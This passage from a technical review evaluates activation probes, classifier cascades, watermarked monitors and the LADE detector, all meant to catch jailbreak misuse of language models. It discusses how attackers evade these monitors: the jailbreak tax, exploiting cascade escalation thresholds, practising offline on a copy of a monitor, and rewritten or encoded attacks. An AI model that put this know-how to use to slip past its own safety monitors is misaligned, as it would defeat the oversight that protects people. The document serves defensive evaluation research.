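The attacker also has to keep the score low throughout the text. Changing one word alters the activations at every later token, which may lower the score in one place while raising it in another. An exchange classifier also scores the tokens of the answer, which the model writes. These constraints make 64e a poor estimate of what users can achieve. The geometry shows that having many dimensions does not protect a linear probe, but it does not show how much of the available movement a prompt can produce.

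### The jailbreak tax

An attacker might find a prompt that hides the harmful content and get a worse answer as a result. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and defined it as

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

where the accuracy under the jailbreak counts only questions that the model does not refuse. Judging the quality of harmful answers is difficult, so the team made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, and then applied eight jailbreaks. Some cost almost nothing, while one cut accuracy in maths by up to 92%. A jailbreak's success at overcoming refusals had no clear relation to its tax.

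Anthropic found a similar spread in its 2026 study. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, under two attacks that had worked against older classifiers. Random guessing would give 25%, so the last column shows the loss of accuracy above that level.

| Condition | Accuracy | Jailbreak tax | Loss of accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
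| No disguise | 74.2% | – | – |
| Less costly attack | 49% | 34% | 51% |
| More costly attack | 32.3% | 56% | 85% |

The attack that harmed the model's performance more left it little better than guessing. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned by the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm performance even less.

Newer evidence supports that concern. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and general science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. An earlier study by Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from larger models. The choice of attacks may explain the difference, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used encodings, which stronger models decode more reliably. The heaviest losses in the earlier study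 came from attacks that substantially rewrote the question, and a stronger model cannot recover details that the rewriting has removed.

The tax gave defenders little protection against the strongest attack in the 2026 study. Across three models, the attack got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier and reduced accuracy on the harmless questions by less than 5%. Versions of the attack that scored lower on the classifier, and so were harder to detect, did no more damage to answers than the others. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

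Their results come from one family of models and from harmless multiple-choice questions. Losses were larger on questions that need more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test of longer, multi-step tasks. Jailbreaking may therefore still substantially reduce the help someone gets with a long technical project. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current classifiers, so the average loss is weak evidence about attacks that work.

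For probes, a falling tax has two possible meanings. If a stronger model loses less because it decodes disguised requests more reliably, its activations probably represent those requests more clearly, which should help the probe. If the attack instead adds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, the model can answer normally, and the probe has to detect the question despite the added text. The evasion figures don't separate the probe's contribution from the external classifier's, so they don't show how well a probe detects questions despite such text.

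### What attackers can learn without seeing the score

Users of a closed model can't see the probe's score, and a cascade often hides the probe's decision too. If an answer arrives in full, the user can't tell whether the probe passed it or the external classifier reviewed and cleared it.

A service that cuts off an answer partway through reveals both that the classifier was triggered and roughly where the triggering text is. The service could reveal less by stopping later, which would expose more harmful text, or by withholding the whole answer until the check is complete, which would make users wait.

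Hiding the score makes attacks slower but does not prevent them. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested works without access to the classifier's internals. An attacker may also be able to practise on a copy of the monitor, so Aremu and colleagues give theirs a secret key.

### Why a cascade can be weaker than its strongest part

In the simplest cascade, a harmful exchange gets through if either classifier misses it. If the probe misses 2% of attacks at its escalation threshold and the external classifier independently misses 5%, the cascade misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. The external classifier would miss 5% if it ran on every exchange.

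Against an adaptive attacker, the gap can be much larger. If the attacker needed 100 hours to find a way past the external classifier but ten to find a way past the probe, the cascade would hold for about ten hours. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) thought that even a slightly weaker first stage could give such an attacker a significant advantage.

On the team's fixed test, some cascades slightly outperformed the strongest classifier alone. The team attributed this to the two stages making different errors, so that the first removed many of the second's false positives but few of its correct detections. This benefit depends on attacks not being designed to avoid the first stage.

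Anthropic's production system combines the probe's logit with the external classifier's, which makes a low probe score more damaging. Suppose the probe escalated to the classifier at logits above −3 and the system blocked at combined logits above 0 (both thresholds are invented). The classifier would not run if the probe's logit were −3.1. If it were −2.9, the classifier would run but would need a logit above 3.5, or a probability of about 97%, to block the answer.

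The low escalation threshold gives some protection against this. The production probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so an attacker has to keep a harmful exchange's score below those of roughly the top 5.5% of ordinary exchanges. If scores on harmless traffic followed a normal distribution, that threshold would be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.1 for a standalone probe that flagged 0.1%. An attacker would therefore have to lower the score by 1.5 standard deviations more to avoid escalation than to evade the standalone probe. Whether this makes up for the weakness of the first stage depends on how easily prompts can move the score.

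*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result, that a cascade of image classifiers can give a false guarantee even when every classifier's own guarantees are true. Each classifier can certify some of its predictions, which means guaranteeing that no change to the image below a given size would alter them. The cascade uses the first classifier that can certify its prediction, or the last one if none can, and passes on that classifier's guarantee. The first classifier may be unable to certify its prediction for the original image, so the cascade uses the second one's certified prediction. After a tiny change to the image, the first classifier may be able to certify a different prediction, and the cascade switches to that.

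In one experiment, a cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 97% on test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. In almost every experiment, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member. These numbers do not apply to misuse cascades, which have no such guarantees and use a different rule, but in both cases an attacker can change which classifier makes the decision. Mangal and colleagues proposed a weighted vote that keeps the guarantees valid, but it requires running every classifier on every input, which would eliminate a cascade's compute savings.

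### What only tests can settle

Because of how these systems work, a useful answer leaves some trace in the activations, and a simple cascade cannot stop anything its first stage lets through. Testing is needed to find out how far people can lower a probe's score while still getting useful answers.

Developers can test the necessary-representation argument by recording the probe's score and the quality of the answer for each attempted attack. If the lowest-scoring attempts also produced the worst answers, the probe would be detecting something the model needs in order to help. If low scores came with good answers, as Zhu and colleagues found for the strongest attack on Anthropic's deployed classifier, developers could not rely on the argument for much protection in practice.

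When an attack succeeds, developers can train a new probe on some of the successful exchanges and test it on others. If the new probe separates those from harmless exchanges, the activations contained the information needed and the old probe used the wrong direction, so more varied training data might fix the problem. If the new probe also fails, the developers may need a different kind of classifier.

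## Tests on stored attacks

The easiest way to test a probe is to run it on attacks that people or programs have already written. Developers can repeat the test cheaply and compare many designs on the same inputs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published such comparisons. Their best probes did about as well as classifiers that need much more compute, but some simpler designs missed nearly every attack of a particular kind.

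### Measuring detection at low false-positive rates

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on two groups of harmful prompts. About 4,000 came from a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, which the team altered with transformations like those in the training data, including some that were new to the probes. Red-teamers had written another 2,500 for the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a collection with many requests that sound harmful but aren't, so false-positive rates were higher than they would be for ordinary users.

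The AUROC, a common summary of a classifier's performance, is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate (1 minus the miss rate) against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. But 90% of the curve's width covers false-positive rates above 10%, which no service could accept. Two classifiers with nearly equal AUROCs can therefore perform very differently at a usable threshold.

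The team used log-space AUROC instead, which spaces false-positive rates logarithmically and covers only those from 0.001 to 0.1. Scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, it is

log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ D(10^u) du, from u = −3 to u = −1

where D(x) is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of x. Suppose a probe detected 40% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 70% at 1% and 90% at 10%, with straight lines between these points on the logarithmic scale. The average is 0.55 over the first half of the range and 0.80 over the second, so the log-space AUROC is 0.675. Rates between 0.1% and 1% contribute half of the range here, but less than 1% of the width in an ordinary AUROC.

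For comparison, the team trained four external classifiers on the same data, which took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model. The EMA probe's log-space AUROC fell between those of the 2% and 9% classifiers, while the mean probe did worse than even the 0.6% classifier. The team trained both probes in the same way, so the difference between them came from how they pooled the token scores. The comparison with the classifiers may somewhat overstate the EMA probe's relative performance, because the small classifiers would probably have improved with more training data.

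A third kind of classifier, made by retraining only the last layer of the main model, shows why the choice of test set matters. It performed about as well as the 25% classifier. But on prompts like those in the training data, classifiers of this kind had much higher losses than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have rejected a good design. The team's explanation is that a classifier built on a larger model generalises better to unfamiliar prompts.

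The red-teamers did not know about these probes. They were attacking Claude 3.5 models, while the probes read activations from a model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The results therefore show that a probe can detect attacks that people wrote against another system.

The source of the prompts may also have favoured the probes. The red-teamers had been targeting external classifiers that Anthropic had trained by much the same method as the four in the comparison. A wording that gets past one such classifier has a fair chance of getting past another, but nobody had searched for wordings that get past a probe. The team also kept only prompts whose answers an output classifier had flagged as harmful, so the test would leave out any attack whose harmful answer that classifier missed.

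### Attacks by people the probe had not trained on

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All came from red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train a classifier. This is stricter than splitting exchanges at random, which would put near-copies of the same attack in both training and test data because people reuse their own tricks.

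A language model used a rubric to judge whether each answer was harmful, and further filters removed refusals. The classifiers then read up to 20,000 tokens of each exchange, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The attack success rate against the all-layer probe was about 1.4%. The probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

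The team acknowledges that its scoring may underestimate the attack success rate for all three. The team counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even if much of the harmful answer had already appeared.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. All three flagged the same share of WildChat, but most of those conversations have little to do with science. A classifier that tends to flag all detailed chemistry and biology would do well on a test made up of weapons questions and would raise few false alarms in ordinary chats. If the team had set the thresholds on scientific requests, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and would have missed more attacks.

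It is also hard to say how precise the 1.4% is. With 7,000 independent exchanges, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1% to 1.7%. Exchanges by the same person are not independent, though. If 70 people had each contributed 100 exchanges, with a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of any two by the same person (all invented numbers), the effective sample size would be

7,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 642

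and the interval would widen to roughly 0.5% to 2.3%. The team also compared loss functions, smoothing windows and numbers of layers on this dataset, so the winning design probably benefited a little from chance.

On these same exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The team used the Spearman correlation, which compares how two classifiers rank the same exchanges. Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger external classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any combination, well below that of either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

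Choosing the weights on the test set probably inflated the gain only slightly, because weighting the probe and the larger classifier equally, which needs no tuning, worked nearly as well. A cascade that averaged the two logits only when the probe's score was high enough still beat the external classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

The low correlation may partly reflect which systems the red-teamers attacked. If most of them faced external classifiers, they would have kept wordings that such classifiers tend to miss, and the two external classifiers would share those errors. An attacker facing the combined system would look for wordings that lower both scores. The correlation on stored attacks doesn't measure how hard such wordings are to find.

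### Long prompts, conversations and published jailbreaks

Anthropic's tests combine results for many kinds of attack into one number. Kramár and colleagues reported results for each kind separately, and deliberately made the test data different from the training data. They trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts and 41 multi-turn conversations, with no long prompts or jailbreaks. They then chose thresholds on two other datasets, one of ordinary prompts and one of short attacks, using the weights described earlier (50 for false positives on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks).

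The ordinary prompts in this step were unrelated to coding, while those in the test were all about it. This makes the test hard for a cyberattack probe, since harmless code can look much like an attack.

The long test prompts contained large amounts of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began innocently and became malicious. The team produced 17,108 stored jailbreaks by applying published techniques to the harmful short prompts. The table omits two further sets, one of short harmless security questions that resemble attacks and one of attack prompts that a language model had rewritten as narratives.

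| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Stored jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 2.95% |
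| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% |

The selected probe, which uses the ten-token attention windows described earlier, missed 2.41% of the stored jailbreaks and 3.03% of the long attacks. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48% and 99.13%. The ordinary attention probe did just as well as the selected probe on stored jailbreaks but missed 87.88% of the long attacks, so a developer who tested only on jailbreaks could have chosen either of the two.

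The EMA probe missed 5.41% of the multi-turn attacks, compared with 26.25% for the selected probe. However, it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, so it was mostly reacting to the subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% of the attacks and flagged about a fifth of the harmless conversations. The training data included only 41 conversations, so the selected probe was trained on few examples of requests becoming harmful over several turns. More examples might help.

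The selected probe missed 2.41% of the stored jailbreaks and 8.58% of the plain short attacks, although both used the same kind of requests. One likely reason is that well-known jailbreaks have unusual wrappers that look suspicious, which can raise the score of a request the probe would otherwise have missed. The low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that the probe would catch disguises that make a request look ordinary. The team also suspects that some of the test prompts are mislabeled, which would inflate the miss rate on plain attacks.

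Better training might have improved the linear probes' results in the table. On a separate collection of public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a standard logistic regression from earlier work had 0.944. The team attributes this gap to a training setup that they had tuned for much larger probes. Even with better training, a mean over hundreds of thousands of tokens would dilute a short harmful request.

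Miss rates also depended on how much weight the team gave to missed attacks relative to false positives. In an earlier version of the study, the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table shows how this changed the results for the selected design.

| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Stored jailbreaks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
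|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.41% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| 1 | 0.21% | 7.67% | 9.96% | 39.38% |

Allowing fewer false positives on ordinary prompts made the probe miss about three times as many jailbreaks. The same change raised the miss rate of the best design AlphaEvolve found from 11.28% to 47.28%. Google DeepMind's 2.41% and Anthropic's 1.4% are not comparable, because Anthropic allowed false positives on only 0.1% of ordinary conversations and its probe also reads the model's answer.

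Even within the study, small differences between designs may be due to chance. The long-prompt results correspond to 7 misses out of 231 for the selected probe and 229 for the mean-pooled one. The 95% confidence interval for the selected probe's miss rate runs from about 1.5% to 6%, so the probe may be no better on long attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The set is small partly because the team removed 1,711 of 2,147 long prompts because their harmful requests also appeared in the training data. Results also varied with a probe's random starting point, and the starting point that did best on the test data often did much better there than the one the team had chosen using other data.

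### Attack methods left out of training

Both companies tested on some transformations or attacks that were new to the probe, but neither systematically removed one attack method at a time, as *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) did. The team made 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An automated grader decided which attempts had succeeded, and the team trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers.

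When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes predicted success with more than 80% accuracy on three of the models (guessing would give 50%). Next, the team trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods for each model and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until each method had been left out once. Average accuracy on the left-out method fell below 70% for every model except Ministral 8B, and accuracy on individual methods was often worse than guessing. Small neural networks had much the same problem as linear probes.

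A probe can score well on familiar methods by recognising the method. If one method usually works and another usually fails, the probe can predict most outcomes from the method alone. This doesn't help with a method the probe has never seen. Kirch and colleagues draw a different but compatible conclusion, that successful jailbreaks work through different features in the model.

This evidence bears only indirectly on misuse probes. All the requests in the study were harmful, and the probes had to predict which ones the model would answer. A misuse probe must instead separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the harmful subject may remain recognisable when the attack method changes. The training sets were also small, and the best attack method succeeded on only about 31 of the 300 requests for Llama 3.1 8B, which left the probe few successes to learn from.

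Still, the drop is large enough that developers should test misuse probes in the same way. Removing a whole method from training gives a better estimate of performance on new methods than removing random prompts, because random removal leaves other examples of each method in the training data. *False Sense of Security* found a similar drop for probes that do detect malicious inputs when the test texts came from a different source than the training texts.

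### Comparison with the model's own refusals

A probe that flags only requests the model would have refused adds little protection. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore compared 38 activation-based detectors with refusal itself on 15 open models. (A different team wrote the steering proof described earlier.) The detectors included Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal.

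On prompts similar to the training data, every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and a simple classifier based only on words and two-word phrases had 0.96 to 0.98. The main test instead used 2,248 reworded prompts, of which 1,712 were harmful requests disguised with techniques such as slang or persuasive framing, and 536 were harmless requests made to look alarming or like jailbreaks.

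A model's refusals give one false-alarm rate and one detection rate, whereas a detector's rates depend on its threshold. To compare them, the team set each threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
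|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Word-based classifier | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, an external classifier | 39.5% |

Sentence embeddings are vectors that a small separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. A linear probe on the main model's activations at the end of the request caught no more attacks than a classifier using these much simpler vectors. Latent Guard caught more attacks than the model's own refusals did only when it read the last piece of formatting before the reply, where earlier work had found the refusal signal.

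To find out whether that detector was reading the model's decision to refuse, Mishra and colleagues used prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed. Let π_AB be the probability that A's detector gives a higher score to a prompt A refused than to one A answered, with π_BA defined the same way for B. Their measure is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both detectors gave identical scores that depended only on the prompt, Π would be 0. For example, if π_AB were 0.7, π_BA would be 0.3, because every prompt that A refused is one that B answered. A positive Π means that each detector follows its own model's decisions. On a separate set of prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal had a Π of about 0.45.

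On the reworded prompts, every detector with a Π of at least 0.25 caught more than the refusals did, and none of the others clearly did. The apparent improvement came mostly from a finer measurement of the model's decision whether to refuse. The detector applied just before the reply flagged a median of 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused but only 18% of those it answered. The 18% is uncertain because the team counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as an answer, and in an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help.

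The one clear advantage of probes was on persuasive framing. With 2,000 training examples per class, the linear probe at the end of the request outperformed the embedding classifier there on all 15 models, with an AUROC higher by 0.11. This supports the argument that activations contain useful information beyond what simpler text classifiers extract, although the advantage did not appear in the overall detection rate.

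These results should lower expectations for simple probes more than for the ones Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. The study covered open models with up to 32 billion parameters and detectors that read a single token position, with each threshold set using about 24 harmless prompts. Anthropic trained its probe on far more data, and the probe reads the whole exchange. Anthropic also excluded refusals from its test on stored attacks, so the 1.4% does not depend on attacks that the model had already stopped. The main Gemini tests scored prompts whether or not the model would have answered them, so it is unclear how many of the detected attacks would have failed anyway.

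### Why a low miss rate gives no guarantee

A test on a fixed set of stored attacks estimates how often a probe will miss new attacks from the same source. The estimate can be precise if the set contains enough independent attacks. For example, if a probe missed none of 3,000, its true miss rate on new attacks from that source would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

The estimate depends on how common each method is in the collection. If method k makes up a share p_k of the stored attacks and the probe misses a share m_k of them, then

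miss rate on the test = Σ p_k · m_k

Suppose a collection contains the same number of attacks from each of 20 methods, and the probe misses 1% of the attacks from each of 19 methods and 40% of those from the last. The overall miss rate on the test is 2.95%. An attacker who discovers the weak method will use it every time, and the probe will miss 40% of those attacks. If nobody had thought of that method when the developers made the collection, the measured miss rate would have been 1%, but the probe would be no safer.

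More stored attacks make the average more precise but don't remove this problem. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that missed only 2.41% of stored jailbreaks, but they write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

A collection of attacks also becomes less informative with repeated use. Suppose developers test 20 probes on the same 500 attacks, and each probe has a true miss rate of 2%, with independent errors. The probe with the fewest misses will typically show a miss rate of just under 1% by chance alone. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, and say that regular human red-teaming remains essential.

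Stored attacks are more useful for ruling out probe designs than for showing that they work. An attacker doesn't need to adapt to a probe that misses 99% of long attacks, so that result alone is a reason to reject it. Good results are harder to use, even for choosing between two probes. A probe that misses 1% of stored attacks may have a weakness that a person could find in an afternoon, while one that misses 3% may take weeks to defeat.

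## Automated adaptive tests

In an automated adaptive test, a program writes or alters attacks and uses a monitor's responses to choose among them. Developers can run thousands of attempts this way, but the results depend on how good the attacking program is as well as on the monitor.

### Rewritten prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues made their "adaptive red teaming" set by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short cyberattack requests as narratives. The probe they selected missed 42.46% of the 431 prompts in the test portion, compared with 2.41% of stored jailbreaks. They also report false-positive rates on two kinds of harmless text about security.

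| Classifier | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless short security requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 47.56% | 11.41% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 14.15% | 16.78% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 43.39% | 10.07% | 3.28% |
| Selected probe | 42.46% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 27.61% | 5.37% | 6.56% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.65% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
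| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.87% | 6.71% | 13.11% |

Results on stored jailbreaks did not predict results on the rewritten attacks well. The AlphaEvolve design missed more than four times as many stored jailbreaks as the selected probe, but far fewer of the rewritten attacks. The 95% confidence intervals for the miss rate on rewritten attacks are about 24% to 32% for the AlphaEvolve design and 38% to 47% for the selected probe. The choice of prompts therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, although a different random starting point for training might.

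Some of the lower miss rates come from classifiers that flag more inputs of every kind, including harmless ones. The EMA probe missed the fewest attacks in the table but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks than the larger Pro model but flagged about twice as many harmless short requests. With a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks, the selected probe missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks.

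Gemini wrote the final prompts without feedback from the probe, so the set is only weakly adaptive. The team used feedback only earlier, when it improved the attacking model's instructions with AlphaEvolve. This raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. An attempt counted as a success only if it got past a monitor, which the paper does not identify, so the prompts may be harder for classifiers that resemble that monitor.

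In the more adaptive version that the team dropped, the attacking model had ten turns, and after each one it learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The team ran this 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If M of the 20 first turns succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten independent repeats is

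1 − (1 − M/20)^10

With M = 4, this is about 89%. Over all 100 requests, repetition did better than the adaptive procedure. When the team also showed the attacking model successful and failed attempts from other runs, the adaptive procedure did better, but by a negligible margin.

This result mainly reflects the limits of the attacker, a model that couldn't make good use of the feedback. A better program or a skilled person might. Kramár and colleagues do not claim that their techniques do much to stop adaptive attacks.

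### Counting only real harmful help

A rewritten prompt may get past a monitor because the rewriting removed the harmful request. The monitor is then right not to flag it, but a test that counts only flags would record a miss.

Testers need to check the model's answer as well as the monitor's decision, because an automated rewrite can make a harmful request harmless. Suppose a program rewrites 100 harmful requests and the monitor flags 60. Of the 40 it misses, 30 have turned into harmless stories, and the model answers the other 10 harmfully. The raw miss rate is then 40%, but the attack success rate is only 10%.

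Kramár and colleagues had an automated judge compare each answer with the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. They counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was at least as harmful as this baseline. This rule excludes rewritten prompts that no longer contain the original request, but it also excludes answers that would give an attacker partial help.

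### Testing harmless requests in the same format

A monitor can also catch attacks by reacting to their format. If it flags every long story, it will catch all attacks written as long stories, along with a lot of fiction. To detect this, testers can put harmless requests into the same format and compare the two flag rates:

difference = share of harmful requests flagged − share of harmless requests flagged

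A monitor that reacts only to the format scores about zero, however many attacks it catches.

The Gemini study allows this comparison for conversations because the team built harmless ones that imitate its multi-turn attacks. The difference was only 19 percentage points for the EMA probe, compared with 62 for the selected probe and 67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These estimates are rough because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 harmless conversations. At that size, the 95% confidence interval for the selected probe's false-positive rate would be about 6% to 22%.

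The study has no harmless requests rewritten as narratives, so the same comparison isn't possible for the 431 rewritten attacks. The EMA probe may have flagged them because it detected the harmful requests in them or because they were about security.

### A guard that combines several layers

Liu, He and colleagues make a much stronger claim for a guard called Sentinel in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security, 2026). Sentinel reads the activation at the prompt's last token from several layers. A small neural network scores each layer, and a logistic regression combines the scores. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so the team selects layers whose probes respond differently. The idea is that an attack that hides a request at one layer may leave it visible at another.

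The paper reports detection accuracy above 94% under "white-box adaptive prompting", while the baseline moderation systems fell below 70%. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it is less useful than a miss rate at a stated false-positive rate. If half the test inputs were harmless and the guard flagged none of them, 94% accuracy would mean it missed 12% of the attacks. Some of the test collections, including I2P, also come from research on image generators, so they provide less evidence about requests for technical help with weapons or cyberattacks.

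Combining layers makes an attack harder if the attacker targets only one of them, but an attacker with full access can look for prompts that lower the combined score. Aremu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers with full access defeated monitors that read activations. In their own experiments, an attacker who couldn't even query the deployed monitor evaded a probe in 93% of harmful answers. Sentinel may be a better guard than that probe, but a difference this large could also arise because Sentinel faced a weaker attack.

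### A monitor with a secret key

Two ordinary probes trained on the same model and similar data are likely to learn much the same direction. Aremu and colleagues address this weakness with activation watermarking, which uses a random direction and keeps it secret.

At each chosen layer, a secret key generates a random direction w. The developers then fine-tune the language model, so that harmful answers produce activations closer to w and harmless answers produce activations closer to −w. A penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of the original model. To check an answer, the monitor calculates the following at every token:

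c = (h·w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

Here, c is the cosine of the angle between the activation h and the secret direction. The monitor adds up c over the layers, averages the sums over the answer's tokens with more weight on later ones, and flags the answer if the average is above a threshold.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 3,600 numbers per activation, the cosine between them is typically about 0.017 in size. An attacker who finds a prompt that lowers the score for one key should therefore learn little about the score for another.

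The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The attacker knew the method and had the original model, but did not have the key or see the deployed monitor's decisions. The attacker could build a watermarked copy with their own key and search for prompts that got harmful answers past it. The team tested each key on 200 harmful prompts. For comparison, it trained an ordinary probe on the same data and layers, and gave the attacker an independently trained probe to practise on.

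The table gives the share of harmful answers that evaded each monitor at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacker used the same automated search in both columns, but had feedback from a practice monitor in only one.

| Monitor | Input | Evasion without monitor feedback | Evasion with monitor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
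| Activation watermark | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The most relevant result for developers who plan to rely on probes is that evasion of the probe rose from 75% to 93%, although the attacker had never queried the deployed probe. Retraining a probe on the same data therefore gives little protection against someone who has the model's weights. The experiment does not show how well such attacks would carry over to a closed model.

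A real attacker can choose the better of the two attacks, and the simpler one evaded the watermark 68% of the time. That makes 68% the fairer figure to compare with 93% for the probe and 88% for Qwen3Guard. The watermark still does better than both, but by much less than the figure Aremu and colleagues emphasise would suggest. They focus on the fall to 37% under the other attack, which is less than half the lowest rate for the other monitors.

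The text classifiers probably did better here than they would against a real attacker. The practice monitor for both was a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, whereas a real attacker could practise on an exact copy of either classifier, since both are publicly available.

Aremu and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on the watermark, keeping only prompts that evaded four different keys. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 passed, and six of these also evaded a fifth key. They calculate an end-to-end success rate of 0.6%. However, the search takes place offline, so the provider never sees the 984 rejected candidates. An attacker who submitted only the 16 that passed would get six past the monitor, a success rate of 37.5%. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 18% to 61%.

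Results also varied widely by type of attack. The team developed attacks on a watermarked version of a different model, Mistral-7B, and then used them on Qwen. Depending on the type, between 0.24% and 13.21% of these attacks obtained harmful answers undetected, and those using multiple languages did best. An average over the types would understate the risk from someone who tries each and keeps the one that works.

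Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can see the monitor's decisions, so their results apply to a service that only logs flags, not to one that cuts off flagged answers. Replacing a leaked key means fine-tuning the language model again, which takes much more compute than retraining a probe. The fine-tuning also slightly reduced the model's ability, with a loss of 2.2 percentage points on a programming benchmark.

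### A monitor that reads output probabilities

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes LADE, a monitor that uses the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer rather than its activations. LADE uses the probabilities of 500 tokens, selected because their average probabilities differed most between harmful and harmless requests. It blocks a new request if the average distance between its 500 probabilities and those of the five nearest requests in a collection of known harmful ones is small enough.

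LADE relies on the computation of the model it protects, as probes do, though it isn't a probe. Lee and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew every component, including the threshold and the collection of harmful requests. They used 50 harmful prompts, with Llama-3-8B as the main model. They also ran equivalent attacks, with the same search budget, on four external classifiers.

| Monitor | Flagged under the original attack | Flagged under the adaptive attack |
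|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

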